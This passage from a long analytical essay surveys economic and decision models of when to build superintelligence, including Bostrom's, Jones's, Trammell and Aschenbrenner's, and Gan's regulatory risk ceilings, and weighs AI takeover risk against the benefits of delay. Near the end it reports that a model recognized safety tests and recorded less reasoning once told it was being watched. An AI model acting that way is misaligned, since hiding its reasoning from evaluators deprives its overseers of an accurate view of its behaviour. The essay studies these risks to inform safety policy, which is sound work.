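Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct. He regards it as one part of a more plausible mixture of views, and thinks it makes sense to work out what each part implies when the subject is complicated. Some of his earlier papers, including the one on astronomical waste, did this for the impersonal view. He added that governments also mostly serve their living citizens, spending far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people now alive, and leaving debts to later generations.

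Other commenters defended the paper's approach. One pointed to falling birth rates, how people save, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Another objected to the comparison with killers, saying that some people who devote much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold person-affecting views, because they don't see how creating new happy people helps anyone while others suffer.

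Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all living people went on to have happy lives. I find this convincing as a description of what people want. The evidence about birth rates and savings shows that people give the future a low weight, not the zero weight the model requires.

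Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the paper's account of what existing people want is too narrow, because they also want their children to have happy lives and the world to go on, and some want to live in a world they can understand. In the paper's section on concern for others, Bostrom argues that old people would wait longer for the sake of the young and young people would wait less for the sake of the old, so the two effects roughly cancel out. This argument works for love between people who are already alive, but nothing offsets a wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that this wish belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he hasn't written.

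In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects more angrily. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for speed and then, if anyone complains, say he was only exploring one perspective. Haggstrom thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly when the part they postpone might come too late. He also doubts that the life-year totals have much to do with what people want. He suggests that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. In his view, it would be paternalism to override them on the ground that they have misunderstood their own interests.

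He would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that the paper doesn't mention it. Kulveit raised a related objection, that the patient in the surgery analogy decides whether to have the operation, while a planner in the model decides for everyone. Bostrom answered that a patient can still use an analysis of the odds, and that one can study how each choice would affect people without settling who should choose. That is fair, since consent doesn't change the arithmetic, but it does change what a planner may do with the result, especially when the best dates for superintelligence for a 30-year-old and a dying person are two decades apart.

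In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that the launch kills. One commenter objected that, in the launch-or-never model, this makes a 97% chance that everyone dies no worse than a certainty that 97% of people die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second bargain monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future would consider the first worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have descendants. The commenter concluded that such a person can't accept the first bargain without also accepting the second.

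Bostrom replied, as he did about the 97% in general, that the model is about life expectancy and leaves a great deal out. I think the objection succeeds against anyone who uses the model as a complete guide to action, which Bostrom says he doesn't do. The footnote can also support a higher tolerable risk. A misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of misalignment may be higher than that of extinction. If such a system killed 90% of people and the rest still got their 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140 even if misalignment were certain.

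The commenter who found the misprint also tested how much the best delay depends on leaving out future people. He supposed that existing people would give up 10% of their maximum life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay for existing people alone is eight months. With the 10% sacrifice, it is 11 years, and existing people can still expect about 1,000 years of life.

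In the running example, the same sacrifice lowers life expectancy from 910 years to 819. The wait roughly doubles, from 9.4 years to 19.6, and the launch risk falls from 18.6% to 6.3%. Expected life-years change slowly around the best date, while the launch risk keeps falling by a tenth every year, so someone with even a mild concern for future people would wait long enough to cut the risk by two-thirds.

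## Weighing economic growth against extinction risk

For Bostrom's planner, the main benefit of superintelligence is longer life. Economists have mostly studied the possibility that AI could make people much richer. The risk of extinction that this wealth would justify depends on how much people gain from extra consumption once they are rich.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. The calculations are in his 2023 working paper of the same title.

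### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose that the AI raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a constant extinction hazard δ. After T years, consumption has grown from c0 to c0 × e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Jones keeps the arithmetic simple by having all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. The planner chooses T to maximize

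e^(−δT) × u(c0 × e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the welfare from a year of life at consumption c, and death counts as zero. Population size and the discount rate drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss alike.

Running the AI for slightly longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner weighs the expected loss of life against the extra growth, and stops when v(c) = g/δ. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at around $250,000 and yearly consumption per person at around $40,000, so v is about 6.

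If the AI delivers 10% growth at an extinction risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, and the planner runs it until v, the value of a year of life, has risen from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is already below v, so the planner never switches the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and nobody knows enough to choose between them. An error of one percentage point in the risk could therefore determine whether the planner uses the AI for decades or never uses it.

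### Why the planner is cautious

How soon v reaches 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. At γ = 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before. On a scale where a year of an average American's life today is worth 6, no amount of consumption can then raise that value above 7.

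With logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, Jones's planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. At γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk is 4%. At γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%. Jones focuses on γ of 1 and above because most work in macroeconomics does.

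Poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want to run even the AI with the 2% yearly risk for about five years, a total risk of 10%, while the average American would not want to run it at all.

Jones's second model spreads growth over time and replaces the yearly hazard with a single extinction risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner counts everyone alive at each date, including people born later, and discounts the future moderately. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which the planner would adopt the AI.

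| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

A planner with γ = 2 wouldn't accept much risk even in exchange for infinite consumption, because that would raise the value of a year only from 6 to 7.

Lower mortality makes the planner willing to accept much more extinction risk, for the same reason that Bostrom's planner accepts high risks. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer. Halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At γ = 2, this would justify a risk of about 26% even if growth stayed at 2%. Raising growth to 10% adds only three percentage points. So the argument for accepting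 a large risk depends almost entirely on AI lowering mortality, and an AI that only raised incomes would have to be nearly safe.

Caring more about the future can make the planner accept either less or more extinction risk. At γ = 2, lowering the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points reduces the risk that Jones's planner would accept for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. But if the AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Halving mortality makes the future about eleven times as valuable to the planner, partly because the birth rate per person stays the same, so the population grows faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born every year, and doubling their lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50%. The 91% figure therefore depends heavily on counting extra people as a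 benefit.

Like Bostrom's footnote on the fraction of humanity killed, this approach treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and that their view would lead to more cautious limits.

### Growing without AI and waiting for safety

The first model overstates the benefit of AI because it assumes the economy has no other source of growth. In Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), adding growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2, a planner who expects no growth without AI would accept up to a 12% risk to get 10% growth, but only up to 4.9% if the economy would grow at 2% anyway.

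Houlden also lets the planner pause deployment while safety research continues, an option that Jones mentions but does not model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. The code had returned choices that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause is optimal for certain input values.

With the running example's launch risk, Jones's second model implies that a planner with γ = 2 who expects only faster growth should wait about 41 years, until the risk is 0.7%. If the AI also halves mortality, the best wait is about 22 years, and the risk at launch is 4.8%. Even at γ = 1.01, a planner who expects only faster growth should wait about 21 years, until the risk is 5.5%.

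These launch risks are far below the limits in Jones's table. Those limits, like Bostrom's 97%, apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. The economy still grows at 2% during the wait.

In 2025 Jones estimated how much society should spend on making AI safer. At the usual American valuation of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger comes within the next two decades, he estimates that spending 5% of GDP a year to prevent it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. This result depends on a guess about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

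### When faster growth is safer

In Jones's models, a planner who decides against AI faces no further danger of extinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner challenges this assumption in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), suggesting that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would then raise the risk at first but improve the odds of long-run survival.

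The later versions with Philip Trammell separate two reasons for this. The simpler one is that faster progress leaves less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard is then

∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

or the danger at each level divided by the speed at which civilization passes through it. If technology never makes the world safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it eventually does, moving faster lowers the total.

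For example, suppose civilization has to pass through two stages of technology before it is safe. At normal speed, each stage takes 20 years, with a hazard of 1% a year in the first and 2% in the second. The cumulative hazard is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the chance of catastrophe is 45%. At double speed, each stage takes 10 years, so the cumulative hazard is 0.3 and the chance of catastrophe is 26%.

After 20 years the speed-up would look like a mistake, because the slow civilization would not yet have reached the more dangerous stage. By then the fast civilization has run a 26% risk and the slow one 18%. A civilization that stops in the first stage faces a 1% risk every year it stays there. After 60 years it has run the same 45% risk, and its annual risk is still 1%.

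Speed has a different effect on transition risk, which is the danger that comes from making an advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time an advance takes but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, so the total risk stays the same if ζ = 1 and rises if ζ is above 1. They find that Jones's model of AI matches the ζ = 1 case. The planner should stop at some level of technology, but how fast it gets there doesn't change the total risk.

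| Speed | State risk only | Transition risk, ζ = 1 | Transition risk, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 70% | 45% | 26% |
| Normal | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Double | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Stop at once | 100% eventually | 0% | 0% |

When both kinds of risk are present, an intermediate speed can be safest. Suppose the cumulative hazard of 0.6 at normal speed is half state risk and half transition risk with ζ = 2. The total at s times normal speed is then 0.3/s + 0.3 × s, which is lowest at normal speed. In their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and safety.

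### Richer societies buy more safety

The second reason to expect growth to reduce risk is that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who divides the economy's potential output between consumption and safety. At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises as technology advances. Later the planner spends a growing share of output on safety, and the hazard falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as a country develops.

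The hazard falls fast enough for long-term survival only if γ is above 1. The value of the future then approaches a ceiling while the value of extra consumption keeps shrinking, so the planner drives the hazard towards zero. If γ is 1 or below, the planner still values extra consumption so much that a catastrophe eventually happens. The diminishing returns to consumption that make growth safe in the long run in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also make the planner in Jones's model reluctant to use AI.

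In the simulation, extinction risk is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall after about 25 years. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it removes ten years of a small risk. Even if the argument is right, a modest speed-up adds little to the chance of survival unless today's risk is much higher than 0.1% a year.

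### Testing the assumptions

Jones's first model assumes a constant risk per year. If most of the danger came when the AI was first switched on, a planner who had survived the first months should keep it running, and if the danger grew with capability, the planner should stop sooner. Surviving for a few years also reveals little about the size of a small risk. A planner with logarithmic utility who thinks yearly risks of 1% and 2% equally likely should run the AI for about seven years, but surviving that long raises the probability of the 1% risk only from 50% to 52%.

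The planner also has to be able to stop on time. At γ = 2 and a 1% yearly risk, running the AI for the best length of time, 4.5 years, raises expected welfare by only 1.4%. Running it for ten years cancels that gain, and running it any longer is worse than never starting. That leaves little room for error for a government that has to shut down an unwilling industry. Competition leaves even less, since firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues may race even when the prize isn't worth the danger.

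For growth to reduce extinction risk, societies also have to use their wealth for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think the true effort was much larger because regulation also sacrifices consumption. By comparison, one percent of GDP in the United States alone is roughly $300 billion. If Jones is right about how much spending is justified, governments aren't behaving like the planner in these models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) identifies lack of coordination as one reason the hazard could fail to fall. In Aschenbrenner's original paper, there may be no policy that can prevent an eventual catastrophe if a larger economy is much more dangerous and the returns to research diminish quickly.

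The philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. But according to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objects that Aschenbrenner's original model ties danger to consumption, when the worst risks plausibly come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model answers this objection. It does in part, because the hazard now also rises with technology, but it still assumes that giving up consumption can offset the danger of any new technology. This is more plausible for a pandemic, which a rich country can detect early and vaccinate against, than for a superintelligence that resists control.

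A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum thread, thought the argument for speed would fail if the peak of the risk curve were high enough. But if civilization has to cross the peak anyway and the danger depends only on technology, a higher peak is a reason to cross it quickly. The commenter's worry is stronger if waiting lowers the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves over time, so that the hazard is A(t)/(1 + t)², where A(t) is the level of technology. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If technology grows faster than in proportion to 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is infinite and survival is impossible.

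Speed might itself cause a catastrophe, for instance if developers deployed each new AI system before they had learned from the failures of the last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can make up for some of this, because a planner who sees the danger rise will spend more on safety. Once the planner is already paying for safety, a brief speed-up still lowers total risk if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1),

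where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to safety spending. With the values from their simulation, the limit is 5, far above the limit of 1 without policy. But they warn that the formula exaggerates how cheaply one safety effort can cover several experiments at once. A system that detects new pandemics protects against many laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Tests designed for one AI model may likewise miss the dangers of the next.

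The argument for speed is about technology as a whole, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that targeted restrictions may still reduce risk. Delaying the launch of superintelligence while medicine, pandemic detection and AI safety research continue is very different from stagnation.

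## A limit on risk and a limit on delay

A government that only wanted to slow down AI would need a rule it could enforce on the companies. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several for the United States. The project, a nonprofit research group, wants the world to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look*. Its preferred rule caps the existential risk that each company may run in a month, for example at 1%, and outside assessors would estimate the risk. But the project also wants the United States to stay ahead of China, which limits how long any delay can last.

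Gan studies whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline on delay when it must make both promises before anyone knows how productive safety research is. If the research is very productive, a lab can get under the ceiling after a short delay. If it is weak, this takes the lab years, and its rival overtakes it.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan's scenario follows a worked example in the proposal. It starts at the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a company's software engineering, and ends at an AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The risk cap lowers that chance to about 40%. The project calls the cap a safety-case regime because companies have to argue that their systems are safe enough. The project estimates that America leads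 China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models.

These are one group's tentative judgments. The project offers the 18 months, the 75% and the 40% "for the sake of example", as figures that future assessors might arrive at. It says it is highly uncertain about the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some outside support to the estimate of the lead. It puts China six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 months if it couldn't follow American work.

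Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%.

### Capability, knowledge and hazard

In the model, capability F rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff. The lab's computing power K doubles every six months. At full speed, 45% of it goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. If x is the share for capability research, capability grows at the rate

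dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K).

Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so four times as much computing power makes research only twice as fast. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff, since better models speed up research. At full speed, the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S. If s is the share of computing power for safety, the stock grows each month by

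dS/dt = a × 0.0861 × y(s), where y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05).

The unknown productivity is a, and Gan gets a = 1 by fitting it to the project's figures. Half of the usual learning needs no computing power of its own, such as what the lab learns by studying its deployed models. The other half has diminishing returns to computing power, so raising the safety share from 5% to 100% multiplies the rate of learning by only 2.74.

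The monthly hazard of catastrophe is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state risk of running a model of capability F, and k(F) is the transition risk of each unit of capability gained. Each extra 0.69 (ln 2) of knowledge halves both risks. At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month. A month at the 1.20 level would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe. Three-quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months.

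Gan gets the figure of 0.0861 by treating the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research and no growth in computing power. The 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386 and the 40% risk to 0.511. The pause adds 0.018, so a year of research has to cut the remaining hazard to about 36% of what it was, or by 8.3% a month. That is about ten times as fast as in the running example, where a year of research removes 10%.

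### The minimum learning time

Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. With no safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. A lower limit on the time needed follows in a few steps:

- To cut the hazard by a factor of 57, the lab needs ln(57) ≈ 4.05 of knowledge, or about 5.8 halvings.
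- With all its computing power in safety research and a = 1, it gains 0.0861 × 2.74 ≈ 0.236 a month, so each halving takes about 2.9 months.
- The total is 4.05/0.236, or 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for the takeoff at full speed and 12 of delay. If research is only a fraction a as productive as the fitted value, the minimum becomes 17.2/a months, which is within the deadline only if a is at least 0.57. At half the fitted productivity, the lab would need more than 34 months, and no rule could meet the limits on both risk and delay. The 0.57 threshold is optimistic because it assumes that safety research takes all the computing power for 30 months, leaving none for building the final model.

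The result is sensitive to the lead. If the rival needed only six months to catch up, 24 months would be available and the minimum productivity would be 0.72. It is even more sensitive to the fitted rate of learning. If a year of ordinary safety work removed only 10% of the hazard, as in the running example, getting the same final model under the ceiling would take at least 14 years.

Gan reports that the productivity threshold of 0.57 stays the same if the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion, down to 0.0018 a month in the last case. If a regulator thought the full-speed risk was 25% but kept the original ceiling of 0.0492, the threshold would fall to about 0.35, and at a 5% risk to about 0.11. People who disagree about the danger could therefore agree that a given ceiling is worth having and still disagree about whether a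 lab can meet it in time.

### Learn, then replay

To show that a lab could keep both promises, Gan describes a policy he calls "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research, and its models don't become more capable. Then it follows the full-speed development schedule exactly, one year late.

Growing computing power makes this possible. In a year the lab's computing power quadruples, so one-eighth of it is as much as half was before:

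0.125 × K(t + 12) = 0.5 × K(t).

The lab can therefore match the original schedule with 12.5% of its computing power and use the other 87.5% for safety research. With slower growth, it would have to accept either less safety research or a later finish, though diminishing returns make the tradeoff less severe. In a version with only state risk, the policy requires productivity 3% above the theoretical minimum when computing power doubles every six months. Gan's formula gives 17% when computing power doesn't grow.

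In the main scenario the gap is wider, because the lab is still advancing when it reaches the final model. State risk and transition risk are equal at that point, so the hazard before any protection is twice 2.82. The lab must halve the hazard one more time, which brings the total knowledge it needs to 4.74. At the fitted productivity, the learning year produces about 2.8 and the 18 months of replay produce about 4.0, for a total of 6.85. The policy stays under the ceiling as long as productivity is at least 4.74/6.85, or 0.69, of its fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether a better policy would work.

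At a research productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75% risk at full speed, but the 75% assumes the higher, fitted productivity. Compared with full speed, the policy cuts the risk from roughly 88% to 8% at a productivity of 0.69, and from 75% to 2% at the fitted productivity.

Customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan values services by their amount and quality, with diminishing returns, and compares three versions of the policy.

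| Version | Productivity needed | Risk at the fitted productivity | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
| Cheapest version if a is at least 1 (7.5 months of learning) | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

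If evidence let a regulator rule out productivity below the fitted value, the regulator could choose the cheapest version, which keeps serving customers during the replay. The five-year loss would then fall from 13% to 4.1%.

The five-year losses look small because computing power keeps doubling every six months. After five years it has grown about a thousandfold, so the later years provide far more services than the first two. If growth slowed, the lost months would matter more. In the model, computing power also grows at the same rate whether or not the lab sells anything. A real company with no revenue for two and a half years would need outside funding for its data centers. With a 36-month takeoff, customers would wait 48 months and lose 43% of five-year services.

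### Fixing the dates or fixing the hazard

The AI Futures Project's other options are easier to enforce than a cap on risk. It suggests a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Alternatively, a government could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, or forbid them to use any model less than nine months old for AI research.

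These rules fix how a lab uses its resources, regardless of how productive safety research turns out to be. Under them, productivity affects the risk but not the dates of development, because the equation for capability contains neither a nor S. A ceiling limits the hazard and lets the dates vary. Gan's simulated lab, which slows down whenever it would otherwise break the ceiling, finishes 12 months late at the fitted productivity, 25 months late at half of it and 52 months late at a quarter. Pollution policy involves a similar trade-off, since a tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity uncertain, and a cap does the reverse.

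The table gives the risk of catastrophe under each rule. Gan adjusts every rule to delay development by 12 months, except the last, which takes computing power from customers and causes no delay. Gan also rescales the hazard so that development at full speed always carries a 75% risk.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Half of knowledge carries over | Danger continues after the takeoff |
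|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% | 28% | 11% |
| Pause, research computing power to safety | 20% | 54% | 33% | 20% |
| Pause, all computing power to customers | 63% | 69% | 66% | 63% |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 65% | over 99% | 77% | 23% |
| Only older models for AI research | 68% | 87% | 75% | 45% |
| More safety research, no slowdown | 46% | 68% | 54% | 42% |

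The ceiling does badly at the fitted productivity because the lab changes nothing until month 13, when it first hits the limit, and then stays at the highest permitted hazard until it finishes. A monthly ceiling does little to limit the total risk, since thirty months at a monthly hazard of 0.0492 add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than racing. "Learn, then replay" meets the same ceiling with a total risk of 2%, so most of the difference comes from doing the safety work early. As an alternative, Gan mentions a budget for cumulative hazard, which would limit the total directly.

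The 65% is also higher than the project's own estimate that a cap on risk would reduce the danger to about 40%. Gan used that 40% to fit the productivity of safety research, but he represented the cap as an early pause. His simulated ceiling reduces the danger to 40% only if research is more productive than he fitted, by a factor somewhere between 1 and 1.5. Besides delay, the project expects a cap to make companies switch to safer but less efficient designs, or withdraw a model they caught misbehaving. Gan's model includes neither response.

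If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk. Minimum shares raise it from 75% to about 80%, because the lab spends more months with each dangerous model. Allowing only older models for research raises it to about 92%. An early 12-month pause still lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points, because the lab has more computing power when it resumes and gets through the later stages faster.

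One mixed rule, with constant shares of about 8% for capability research, 50% for safety and 42% for customers, works fairly well. In all ten versions of the safety technology that Gan tries, the risk falls and the delay is at most 11.5 months. But the highest monthly hazard in those simulations is 0.42, more than eight times the original ceiling.

### Pausing early or late

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff. It argues that each month of delay is worth more then, because going too fast is most dangerous at that point and smarter AIs could help with alignment. In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, the best time to pause is at the very start.

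Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, w the monthly hazard of standing still, and m the knowledge that a month of research adds. If the lab afterwards follows the same path as before, a short pause saves

m × A − w

of cumulative hazard per month. This is the condition in Binder's and Bostrom's models again, with safety progress on one side and exposure on the other. At the start it comes to 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or 0.117. Later there is less hazard ahead for new knowledge to reduce, and the current model is more dangerous to live with. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause after month 15.9 raises the total risk.

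A year-long pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety and the original schedule resumed afterwards, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Making research three times as productive by the end of the takeoff doesn't change the best date to start the pause. If half of all knowledge becomes useless along the way, the best date moves to month 2.1, but waiting until then gains almost nothing. If both are true, the best date moves to month 9.2. Even on these assumptions, which favor the project's view, the risk is 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once, and a government that planned to pause late might miss the best date.

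A ceiling can force a later pause. If productivity rises, knowledge fades and the ceiling is loosened to 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8 to work. If it starts earlier, too little of the knowledge survives to protect the final models, and if it starts later, the lab has already broken the ceiling. At the original ceiling, no starting date works because the lab goes back to devoting its usual 5% to safety research after the pause.

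### How much rests on the assumptions

Learning first works only if safety knowledge from weak models protects strong ones. Techniques for finding deception in one model might fail on a successor that thinks differently, and no experiment can yet test how well they carry over to an AI that outperforms every human expert. If half of the safety knowledge is lost over the takeoff, the "learn, then replay" policy needs a research productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69, so a regulator couldn't be sure of keeping both promises even if the fitted value were exactly right. If research instead becomes three times as productive during the takeoff, the policy needs 0.64, while the theoretical minimum falls to 0.22. Between those two values, some policy with later research might succeed where this one fails.

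A limit on risk also requires someone to measure the risk. The AI Futures Project would give outside assessors the same access as employees and average their estimates. It admits that companies would pressure the assessors and that their judgments would be subjective. The tests are also becoming less reliable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could recognize a test about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning after they told it someone was reading.

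Moderate errors in the reported hazard matter fairly little in Gan's model, because each halving of the hazard takes only about three months of full-time safety research. If the true hazard were twice what the assessors reported, the "learn, then replay" policy would need a productivity of 0.79 to stay under the ceiling. If the hazard were ten times as high, it would need 1.03. Uncertainty about productivity is a harder problem. To make the guarantee at all, the regulator must be able to rule out a productivity below 0.69, and it has no measurements to go on.

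The model assumes that labs obey. A lab required to do only safety research for a year could pass off capability research as safety work, and the project expects regulators to find the two very hard to tell apart. The project would make companies publish the code and results, so that any capability advance would also help their competitors. It would start with a minimum safety share of about 5%, whereas "Learn, then replay" starts at 100%. Gan also simulates the case in which a fifth of safety computing power speeds up capability research. The risk then rises from 20% to 26% with the early pause, and from 65% to 99% under the ceiling.

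Competition gives companies a reason to cheat. 80,000 Hours points out that each week a company holds back gives rivals time to win its customers, investors and researchers. It also notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

The "learn, then replay" policy uses up the whole lead, so the lab reaches every milestone just as the rival would catch up. A shorter version of the policy would need a productivity of 0.91 if the true lead were six months, and 0.64 if it were 14 months. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown of American research to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because Chinese labs would have less to copy. Gan's fixed deadline doesn't account for this effect.

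Finally, Gan's main scenario leaves out any danger after the last milestone. He suggests that an AI of that ability, if still under control, might help align its successors. If the final model's state risk instead continues, and declines only as research goes on, slowing down late becomes much more useful, because knowledge gained near the end lowers the risk from then on. With the ceiling, the risk is then 23% instead of 65%. With the minimum shares it is 11%, so the case for starting early still holds, but it is weaker than in the main scenario.

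### A limit that changes with the evidence

Gan's regulator commits to a rule and never observes how productive research is. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who learns over time. In their model a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and people find out which by scaling it up or by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting postpones the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares too little about harm or gains too much from success.

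An adaptive speed limit caps how far the firm may scale up the technology by each date, and the cap changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap by working out what it would do if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. Below the cap, the firm does as it likes and pays no tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of caps or taxes gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and however strongly its interests diverge from society's, provided they diverge in the way the paper assumes.

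The intuition is that a reckless firm slows down only when society would want it to. Suppose that scaling up brings society a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 10 if it is harmful, while the firm gets the full gain but bears only half the loss. Society should hold back if the chance of harm is above one-half, but the firm will hold back only if it is above two-thirds. If the firm stops short of the cap, it must have seen evidence that would have persuaded society to stop too. If the firm has no private information, the cap gives society the best result the regulator could achieve. The argument would fail for a firm more cautious than society, because such a firm might hold back a technology that everyone else would want.

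Of the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. That matters for AI because companies that expect a government to give way may try to make that happen. The result still holds if waiting gives people time to make a harmful technology safe, as long as making it safe doesn't get easier at larger scale.

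The regulator still has to estimate how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and be able to enforce the cap. The model also leaves out rivals, so the regulator can hold a technology back for as long as the evidence is bad. With a rival a year behind, it might have to choose between lifting the cap too early and losing the lead.

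## How fast the explosion runs and what accumulates during a pause

In Binder's and Bostrom's models, superintelligence arrives on a single date, so a year of delay postpones it by a year, no matter when the delay begins. But an intelligence explosion starts slowly and speeds up, so how much progress a pause holds back depends on when it happens and on how much cheaper and easier development becomes during the pause.

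### Growth that feeds on itself

Ord's paper of August 2026 works out the mathematics of the loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. If A is capability, the usual equation is

dA/dt = k × A^r,

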